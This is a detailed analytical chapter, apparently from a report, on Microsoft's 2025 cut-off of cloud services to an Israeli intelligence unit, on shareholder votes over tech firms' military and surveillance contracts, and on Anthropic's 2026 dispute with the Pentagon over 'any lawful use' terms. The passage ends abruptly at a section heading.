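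The campaign to make Google drop Nimbus might well have failed even without the contract terms. The contract was worth far more than Maven, and fewer employees objected. Google's managers were also becoming keener on national security work, as their rewriting of the AI Principles suggests. The terms would have mattered most if Google had wanted to restrict the army's access and couldn't, but there is no sign that it ever tried. Microsoft, which supplied the Israeli military under separate contracts, did restrict the military's access to its services in September 2025.

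## Microsoft and the Israeli military's surveillance data, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender to Google and Amazon, so it never accepted the terms that reportedly stop those companies from cutting off the Israeli army. It sold cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense on standard commercial terms, including its acceptable use policy. In September 2025, Microsoft relied on those terms to disable some services used by an Israeli intelligence unit, but kept supplying the ministry with others. This was perhaps the first time a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army since the war in Gaza began, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from a think tank on business and human rights.

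### The first review

In 2024 Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid, a group named after the company's cloud platform, to campaign against Microsoft's contracts with Israel, according to The National (2026). That October Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The vigil was probably the protest that led to the two dismissals labour board lawyers later judged lawful.

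In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) added to the pressure when it found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) restated the Azure finding three months later in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*.

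Microsoft said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm because employees and the public had raised concerns about such reports. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies "to target or harm people" in Gaza. It also said it had no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but Microsoft didn't name the outside firm or publish its report.

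Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These reasonable caveats don't explain what the review missed, because the data reporters described in August was on Microsoft's own servers. IHRB's explanation is that the best-informed employees told the reviewers the least.

### The store of phone calls

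On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record almost everyone. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build it a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands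 held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources argued that the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse.

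How much Microsoft's leaders knew is still disputed. According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership "critical", and in 2023 Microsoft expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A spokesperson said that Nadella had attended only 10 minutes of the meeting, that the relationship was about cybersecurity, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The project's purpose apparently never appears in the documents, so headquarters may not have known, but it is harder to believe that the Israeli subsidiary didn't. One intelligence source said the unit had told Microsoft's local executives that it was running out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest.

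### The second review and the shut-off

Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August, nine days after the report. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited storing data from the mass surveillance of civilians. In May it had summarised the same terms without mentioning mass surveillance, even though employees were already asking about the military's surveillance.

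The protests escalated around 19 August, when employees, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Protesters also kayaked to the waterfront homes of Microsoft executives, and in late August they occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Nasr says in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that police arrested him at two of the August protests.

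On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. His message, published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said two principles had guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and it does not look at its customers' content in this kind of investigation.

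These principles conflict because Microsoft had ruled out examining an archive's content, which would show whether it contained intercepted calls. The reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Those records could show that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands and certain AI services, but no one could tell from storage figures alone whether the data was phone calls or, say, drone video.

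Smith was correspondingly cautious in public, saying that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of" The Guardian's reporting but not saying outright that the unit had carried out mass surveillance. Microsoft was apparently more direct in private. According to *Israel/OPT*, an extract from Davies and Abraham's (2025) report in The Guardian, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms by storing surveillance data on Azure.

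Smith also thanked The Guardian, because its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Companies rarely thank a newspaper for a damaging story, so this is good evidence that the reporting mattered. The lack of access was also a convenient explanation for the failure of the first review, but only a partial one. The emails and storage bills that Covington relied on were Microsoft's own records, and at least some of them must have existed in May. The Guardian's documents had also come from inside Microsoft. Reporters mainly added testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about what the data was, from which Microsoft learned which of its own records to examine.

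Smith's message also departed from Nadella's 2019 argument against withholding technology from elected institutions. Smith wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that like every company it decides "what products and services to offer". Nadella's argument would have been weaker in this case because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections.

It is still uncomfortable for a private company to set limits for an army at war. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, had compared Microsoft's May statement to a tank manufacturer telling a country that it may use its tanks only for certain purposes. But a cloud company keeps its servers on its own premises and runs them for the customer, which a tank maker doesn't usually do with its tanks. Microsoft therefore has more responsibility than a tank maker for how its product is used, and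 more ability to intervene.

### What the press and the protesters contributed

Press coverage appears to have done more than staff protest to cause the shut-off. Staff had campaigned for more than a year and AP had already linked Azure to mass surveillance, but this had led only to a review that cleared the company. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after The Guardian's report. It cited the report as the reason for the second review, and Smith credited it again when he announced the result.

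The encampment began after Microsoft had opened the second review, so it can't have caused that review, but it could still have influenced what Microsoft did with the findings. Nasr told KIRO 7 that the shut-off, a month after the sit-in at Smith's office, was "validation that direct action works". Microsoft acted before Covington had finished. That timing fits his view that managers were under pressure to do something quickly, but it also fits the simpler explanation that lawyers who find a likely breach of contract tend to want it stopped.

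IHRB says that journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's actions, not criticism by staff or whistleblowing. It is hard to accept that staff criticism and whistleblowing played no part, because some of the reporters' sources were from Microsoft and the documents were internal, so the story depended partly on a leak. The sources may have had nothing to do with No Azure for Apartheid, or its protests may have encouraged them to talk.

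EFF credits workers, reporters and civil society together. AFSC, a Quaker organisation, does the same in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, though it says that the press revelations "sparked" the decision. Both are campaign groups, so they have an interest in crediting civil society. In July 2025, 60 investors with $80 million of shares between them had also asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Their stake was tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, so the request probably mattered more as publicity than as a financial threat.

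Legal risk, the main alternative to both explanations, is better seen as one way the press had its effect. The data was in the Netherlands, where European privacy law applies, and IHRB says this exposure alarmed Microsoft. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in a 2022 opinion that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and had noted that the Netherlands was preparing such a law. But the servers had been in Europe for years, and the legal risk probably became urgent because reporters had made the alleged use public.

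Microsoft very likely would not have disabled the services in 2025 without The Guardian's report. The protests' contribution is much less certain. They helped bring about the first review and made it harder for managers to let the second one end quietly. Smith wrote to staff that he knew "many of you care about this topic", which suggests managers were paying attention. The evidence can't show whether the report would have had the same effect at a company whose employees had stayed silent.

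EFF asked Amazon and Google why they couldn't do what Microsoft had done. The Nimbus terms are part of the answer.

### What Microsoft kept supplying

Microsoft has never published a list of the services it disabled. It kept working on Israel's cybersecurity, and many of its agreements with the ministry continued, including licences for Office and Windows, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). In June 2026 the company said it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation. It had named the same services in May 2025, before the shut-off.

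Translation is a sensitive item on that list because AP had reported that the military used Azure to translate intercepted material. Other units may be using translation for harmless purposes, but outsiders can't check. In a letter, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025).

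The shut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance for long, if at all. The Decoder reports that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after The Guardian published its investigation, and that sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. The unit may therefore have removed the data before Microsoft shut off access. Microsoft later acknowledged the reports of a planned move to a competitor.

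If the recordings did go to Amazon under Nimbus, Microsoft's withdrawal may have made the outcome worse, because Amazon has less power to object than Microsoft had. But Microsoft had not used that power in the roughly three years it stored the calls, and it would have lost credibility if it had kept hosting them after confirming part of the story. Unit 8200 might also have managed without any cloud company. One source said that buying its own servers and processors would have been much cheaper than using Azure, although others said the project was too big for military servers.

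### The head of Microsoft Israel leaves

The inquiry then turned to Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In May 2026 the company announced in *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) that its general manager there, Alon Haimovich, would step down at the end of the month. It praised his record on growth and said he was starting a new career path in technology and AI.

The Israeli business newspaper Globes gave a different account in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. It reported that he left after headquarters had investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry, amid concern about violations of the company's code of ethics. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division also left, and Microsoft put the Israeli office under its French one. Aaj TV's *Microsoft Israel head to step down amid military surveillance inquiry* (2026), which summarises a report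 in The Guardian, says the inquiry examined whether Israeli staff were fully open with headquarters, and cites sources who said its findings prompted the departures.

EFF welcomed this as a sign that violating Microsoft's human rights commitments could lead to someone losing their job, but complained that the public had to infer the connection. No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its own actions. The group has a point, since the relationship with Unit 8200 began with a meeting at headquarters that Nadella attended. Even if the local managers concealed what the unit was storing, they may not have been the only people responsible. Somebody in Redmond could have asked why a signals intelligence agency wanted a very large, separate storage area.

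### The new checks

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with a short report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Most of the follow-up concerned *human rights due diligence*, meaning a company's process for finding and reducing the harm its sales may do to people's rights. Microsoft named five areas of action:

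1. Improve the human rights review it carries out before signing contracts related to national security.
2. Look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Review its acceptable use and national security policies periodically, and how they apply when a project grows or political circumstances change.
4. Give employees clearer guidance on acceptable uses and on when to raise a question with someone more senior.
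5. Give employees more ways to report concerns, including a channel called Trusted Technology Review, which Microsoft had opened in autumn 2025 and which accepts anonymous reports.

The second item addresses the most unusual problem in this case, which is that an engineer with an Israeli clearance may learn what a unit is storing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. Microsoft said it would keep obeying clearance laws, so clearer guidance can only partly solve this. But the company could stop relying on cleared employees to tell it whether a customer is following the rules.

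Pre-contract review is useful only if somebody can act on its findings. Google, for example, signed the Nimbus contract despite its own reviewers' warnings. Microsoft didn't say whether its reviewers will be able to block a sale. Periodic reviews may matter more, because the army reportedly became more eager to store surveillance data from Gaza once the war began, well after Unit 8200 had moved onto Azure.

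The anonymous channel lets employees object without risking their jobs in a sit-in. It also keeps their objections inside the company, where managers decide how to handle them. In this case, internal concerns led to a review that found nothing, and Microsoft acted only after outsiders had the story, so employees have some reason to doubt that a better complaints process would have been enough.

None of the five measures would let Microsoft see what a customer stores. The Decoder noted that neither Covington nor Microsoft had looked at the military's data, and that the summary left out the departures in Israel. Microsoft has good reason not to read customers' files, since hospitals and banks use the same cloud and need to trust it. But it could have published Covington's report or the list of disabled services without opening those files. The National reported that in December 2025 shareholders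 had already rejected a proposal for an assessment of Microsoft's due diligence.

### Continuing costs and complaints

Microsoft seems to have lost some business in Israel by restricting a military customer. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported that the Defence Ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. The ministry's computing units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) said the company's local image was at a low. The shut-off is only part of the reason, since Israeli ministries were moving to Google and Amazon anyway because those companies had won the Nimbus contract. It is hard to say how much the Unit 8200 shut-off sped up that move.

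The concession didn't end the protests either. A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as builders of Microsoft's technology, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026). A year after the encampment, No Azure for Apartheid still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military.

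On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum filed a complaint against Microsoft with the Dutch data protection authority, using internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower. Amnesty International's technical staff examined the whistleblower's records. The complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app that Palestinians must use to request permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups say that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands process some of the app's core functions, and that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with location tracking turned on (Federalna, *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca*, 2026). They also cited a technical review that found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but described this as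 a risk, not something they had shown was happening.

Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It said it doesn't monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, but that all customers must follow its terms. It had taken essentially the same position before the Unit 8200 story. The evidence had again come from a leak inside the company. This time, however, a regulator can compel Microsoft to provide information, which reporters and protesters could not. The regulator can also fine a company up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover for certain violations, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

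## Shareholder votes, directors and ethics boards, 2019 to 2026

Investors have asked Microsoft for some of the information that the Dutch regulator could now demand, but they can't compel the company to provide it. In December 2025, about 26% of the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on its human rights due diligence, which is a high share for a proposal about sensitive contracts. But there is no good evidence that such a vote has made a company drop or narrow a contract.

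### How a shareholder proposal works

In the United States, an investor who has held enough shares for long enough can submit a short resolution for a vote at a company's annual meeting. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires the company to include it unless an exception applies. One exception covers proposals that shareholders recently rejected by a wide margin. A proposal needs at least 5% support in its first vote to return, and more after repeated votes.

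Most proposals are advisory because company law generally leaves running the business to the directors. A resolution ordering them to cancel a contract would intrude on that role, so the company could usually keep it off the ballot. Investors therefore make requests, most often for a report. The directors can refuse even if a majority votes in favour, though they might then lose votes at their own re-election.

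Investors are much more willing to ask for information than for restrictions. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, its facial recognition service. According to Daily Times, 2.4% of votes supported ending sales to government agencies, while 27.5% supported a study of the harm to civil rights and privacy. A large vote for a report is therefore not a vote against the contract, and some of its supporters probably wanted Amazon to keep selling and manage the risk better.

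### How founders outvote other investors

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all of the Class B shares. This structure gave co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin 52.7% of the voting power in 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so employees can't use those shares to vote on contracts they object to.

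Proposal 11 at the June 2026 meeting asked for a report on gaps in Alphabet's oversight of data. The report would cover how Google's products might "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments, according to the text published by PRI, an investor network. The proposal got 744 million of 12,370 million votes, or 6.01%. To estimate its support among other shareholders, assume that the holders of Class B shares cast all of their 8,358 million votes against it:

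$$\frac{744}{12{,}370 - 8{,}358} \approx 18.5\%$$

Removing only Page's and Brin's votes, about 7,474 million, puts support at roughly 15%. Both figures are upper limits, because support among everyone else was lower if any of the insiders supported the proposal or didn't vote.

The founders' votes made the defeat look heavier than it was, but the proposal would have lost even without them. It couldn't have won with the founders opposed, because if every Class A vote cast had supported it and every Class B vote had opposed it, it would have got about 32%. A separate proposal to give every share one vote came close to that maximum, with 31.1%.

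Founder control may have decided the result at Palantir, where the three founders hold a special class of shares that gives them 49.999999% of the voting power. In June 2026 a Catholic congregation, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, asked the company to publish an assessment of its products' effects on human rights. The board had said the assessment would produce no "materially useful information". The proposal got 12.47% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigned for the proposal, estimates in *Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace Urge Palantir to Conduct Human Rights* (2026) that 56% of votes from outside the company's leadership supported it. That estimate is an upper limit for the same reason as Alphabet's, but quite possibly most outside investors who voted wanted the assessment.

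### Votes at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft

Amazon's results are a better guide to what outside investors think, because founder Jeff Bezos controlled only about 16% of the votes in 2019. Without his shares, support for that year's facial recognition study was 37%, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. Investors then brought similar proposals every year, along with requests for a report on how Amazon vets customers who might use its products to violate human rights:

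| Year | Facial recognition | Vetting of customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 32% |
| 2021 | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| 2022 | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| 2023 | 37.5% | 34.2% |

The 2020 results come from SOC Investment Group (2020), and the 2021 results from ICCR's *Rekognition* and the vote counts in GeekWire. The 2022 results come from ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022), and the 2023 results from PRI and ICCR (2023).

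In 2024 a proposal on whether Amazon's technology contracts contribute to human rights violations got only 16.8% support. Support was falling elsewhere too, so this doesn't necessarily mean that investors had become happier with Amazon's safeguards. Average support for AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta dropped from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

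Alphabet shareholders have given such proposals little support. An early proposal on the company's work for military and "militarized policing" agencies got 9.22% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies at Google Inc*. In 2025, only 4.5% supported an independent report on whether customers' use of its technology for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributed to abuses, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against the 2025 proposal.

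Proposal 11 had stronger backing than those figures might suggest. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported it, as did a coalition of more than 40 investors. The coalition managed $1.15 trillion, but its members held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. They wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The leaked documents suggest that the answer to both questions is largely no for Project Nimbus.

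Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency". The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that describes its approach as based on Jewish values, objected that the proposal singled out Israel. Nimbus was the only government contract that the supporting statement named, but the proposed report would have covered all governments, and the reported terms of Nimbus made it an obvious example.

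Microsoft's shareholders have become more likely to support proposals on military sales and human rights. In 2022, two proposals on its sales to the US military got 20% and 11% of the vote, according to GeekWire. In December 2025, 26.34% voted for the report on human rights due diligence and 27.48% for one on data operations in "human rights hotspots", according to Microsoft (2025). No other outside proposal at that meeting got more than 14%. The meeting came ten weeks after Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, which probably raised support. The comparison with 2022 is rough because those proposals were about different issues.

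The due diligence proposal is on the ballot again for Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026. Its 56 filers hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They complain that Microsoft, in summarizing its inquiry, didn't explain its methods or say whether the army had used surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, and that it set no deadlines for the improvements it promised. Their case is no longer only about Israel, as they also cite reports that ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

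### Whether companies acted after large votes

Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition is the best candidate for a decision influenced by a shareholder vote. The company filed the 2020 results on 29 May and announced the moratorium 12 days later, so the vote could have played a part. But Amazon made no such concession after the 2019 vote, and support had risen by less than five percentage points since then. The protests over George Floyd's murder explain the timing far better. Directors may have learned from the vote that a halt wouldn't upset many investors, but the vote was probably a minor influence.

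Amazon extended the moratorium on 18 May 2021, shortly before its annual meeting season. It may have wanted to avoid a larger shareholder vote against the company, though letting the moratorium lapse would have caused trouble anyway. The vote against Amazon peaked at about 40% in 2022, but the company still didn't agree to sell less to governments. In defending its record in 2023, Amazon cited work by an outside company, Credo AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Amazon response concerning 2023 AGM shareholder proposals* (2023). An outside evaluation is closer to what the investors had requested than to a change in who could buy the product.

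Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks six months after its 2025 vote, and they overlap with what the investors wanted. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* attributes the changes to an inquiry that began four months before the vote, so Microsoft would probably have announced something similar without the vote. At most, the vote made it a little harder for Microsoft to close the inquiry without any follow-up.

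*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits one proposal with influencing Alphabet before shareholders voted on it. The proposal asked the board to make its audit committee responsible for AI. Alphabet opposed the proposal partly on the grounds that the company had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. This is weak evidence of influence, because Alphabet may have created the committee for other reasons. The committee met once in 2025, and there is no sign that it has altered a contract.

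### Keeping proposals off the ballot

In 2026 Amazon blocked a shareholder vote on a proposal from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, which asked the board to report on whether the company's contracts with Israel's military and the Department of Homeland Security were consistent with its responsible AI policies. Amazon excluded the proposal on the grounds that it resembled earlier ones, including one that got 16.8% of the vote in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). Although 16.8% is respectable for such a vote, it was too low to keep the proposal on the ballot after shareholders had already considered it several times.

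Companies also now face less scrutiny when they exclude a shareholder proposal from the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used to judge whether an exclusion was justified, but it has largely stopped doing so. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis. Amazon said its process was the same as in previous years, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Amazon.com responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report* (2026). That may be true, since the change was in the SEC's role.

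Some investors responded by campaigning against the long-serving members of Amazon's nominating committee, whom they held responsible, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026). This threatens directors more than a request for a report does, but it is less precise, because shareholders can vote against a director over almost any grievance.

The SEC has since proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The religious orders that file human rights proposals will also benefit from this promise.

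### Investors who sold

Palantir has lost several European shareholders over its work for ICE and the Israeli military. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in 2024, citing Palantir's sales to Israel for use in the occupied Palestinian territories. The Belgian firm Argenta removed Palantir from all its funds in March 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds in response to human rights*. The Centre also reported that the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, sold a stake that had been worth €825 million six months earlier. ABP cited risk, cost and sustainability in general terms, so the contracts may not have been its only reason for selling.

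None of these sales is known to have changed a Palantir contract. When a shareholder sells, the shares pass to another investor and the company loses no revenue. Sales can matter if they lower the share price enough to make raising money or paying staff in shares more expensive, but other investors were keen to buy Palantir shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund increased its holding, and the value of that holding rose from $427.5 million to $5.15 billion, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank Takes Major Palantir Position Amid Suspension of Council on Ethics*. That increase was several times the size of ABP's stake, though part of it may have come from a rising share price.

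The Norwegian fund came closer than any other investor to a sale that technology companies would have noticed. Its independent Council on Ethics recommends companies to exclude, and on ethical advice the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar in August 2025 because the Israeli army was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). That was about 11% of the fund. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports that the shares at risk of sale included Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and that the US government had publicly objected to the Caterpillar sale.

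On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the council's work while the government reviewed the rules. Stoltenberg argued that AI and data analysis had blurred the line between military and civilian technology, IPE reported. A rule designed for bomb makers doesn't easily fit a company that sells the same cloud to armies and hospitals, but the size of the likely sale seems to have mattered more than this difficulty. The council had influenced a small part of the portfolio, and politicians suspended its work before it could influence the largest part.

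In Hirschman's terms, the fund gave up exit and kept voice. It voted for Proposal 11 at Alphabet and for the human rights assessment at Palantir, but both proposals failed. Its votes might have carried more weight if the companies had believed it would sell its shares when such proposals failed. In October 2026 an expert committee recommended giving Norges Bank, which manages the fund, more responsibility for following up companies' conduct, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Critics reacted most angrily to the committee's proposal to allow investment in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

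### Directors and the safety bodies of AI companies

Directors have authority that shareholders lack, but no public account of the cases from Maven to Unit 8200 credits a board with changing a sensitive contract. Executives announced nearly all of the decisions in those cases. Capgemini may be the closest to an exception, since a board would normally approve the sale of a subsidiary, but the pressure in that case came from the press and French politicians. Boards meet in private, so directors may have influenced some decisions without outsiders knowing.

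Investors have tried to get directors more involved. In February 2026 New York City's comptroller, who advises pension funds with about $311 billion, asked Palantir's board to commission an independent review of the company's work for ICE and publish the findings (*Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*). Two months later the board opposed a similar proposal from the Sisters.

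Anthropic and OpenAI have bodies that are meant to be more independent of investors than an ordinary board. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

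These powers cover who runs each company and what it releases, but not who may buy its products. The trustees could elect directors who oppose military work, but that would be a slow way to affect a contract that executives negotiate in weeks. OpenAI's committee could act faster if it judged a version built for an army unsafe. It would have less reason to intervene if the army bought a model that the committee had already cleared for everyone else.

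## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's terms, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's executives turned down the Pentagon's terms, the kind of refusal employees at other companies had spent years demanding. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Within hours OpenAI agreed to its own contract, but it had to renegotiate part of it within days because staff and users objected.

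### The "any lawful use" directive

Suppliers' terms usually include an *acceptable use policy*, which lists what customers may not do with a product. An *"any lawful use" clause* overrides that policy and lets a government customer use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made the clause compulsory in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

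Hegseth argued mostly that the military had to adopt AI quickly. He wanted it to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and that reliability was part of Anthropic's concern.

Israel had reportedly obtained similar protection in Project Nimbus, but Hegseth's order covered a whole department's AI purchases. The order would also stop a supplier from disabling services under its standard terms, as Microsoft did in 2025.

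### Anthropic's two exceptions

Neither side disputes most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for classified projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. At that maximum, the agreement would pay about ten times as much per month as Google expected from its first Maven contract.

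Anthropic was willing to do military work. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's memo, officials had told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

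Chief executive Dario Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be disastrous. This objection could lapse as models improve. His objection to surveillance was mainly that Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. As a hypothetical example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people and easily turn them into a profile of each person with AI. A clause that allows every lawful use would not prevent this, even if it caused harm.

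Anthropic couldn't enforce either exception by technical means. It can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. The exceptions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. They still had some value, because government lawyers would have had to take them into account and a known breach would have given Anthropic grounds to leave.

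### The refusal and the government's response

From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. On 24 February Amodei and colleagues met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

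The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that needed to phase it out up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. He also banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute authorised this second ban.

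On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo that justified the formal designation, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in effect, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

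### Why Anthropic's managers held out

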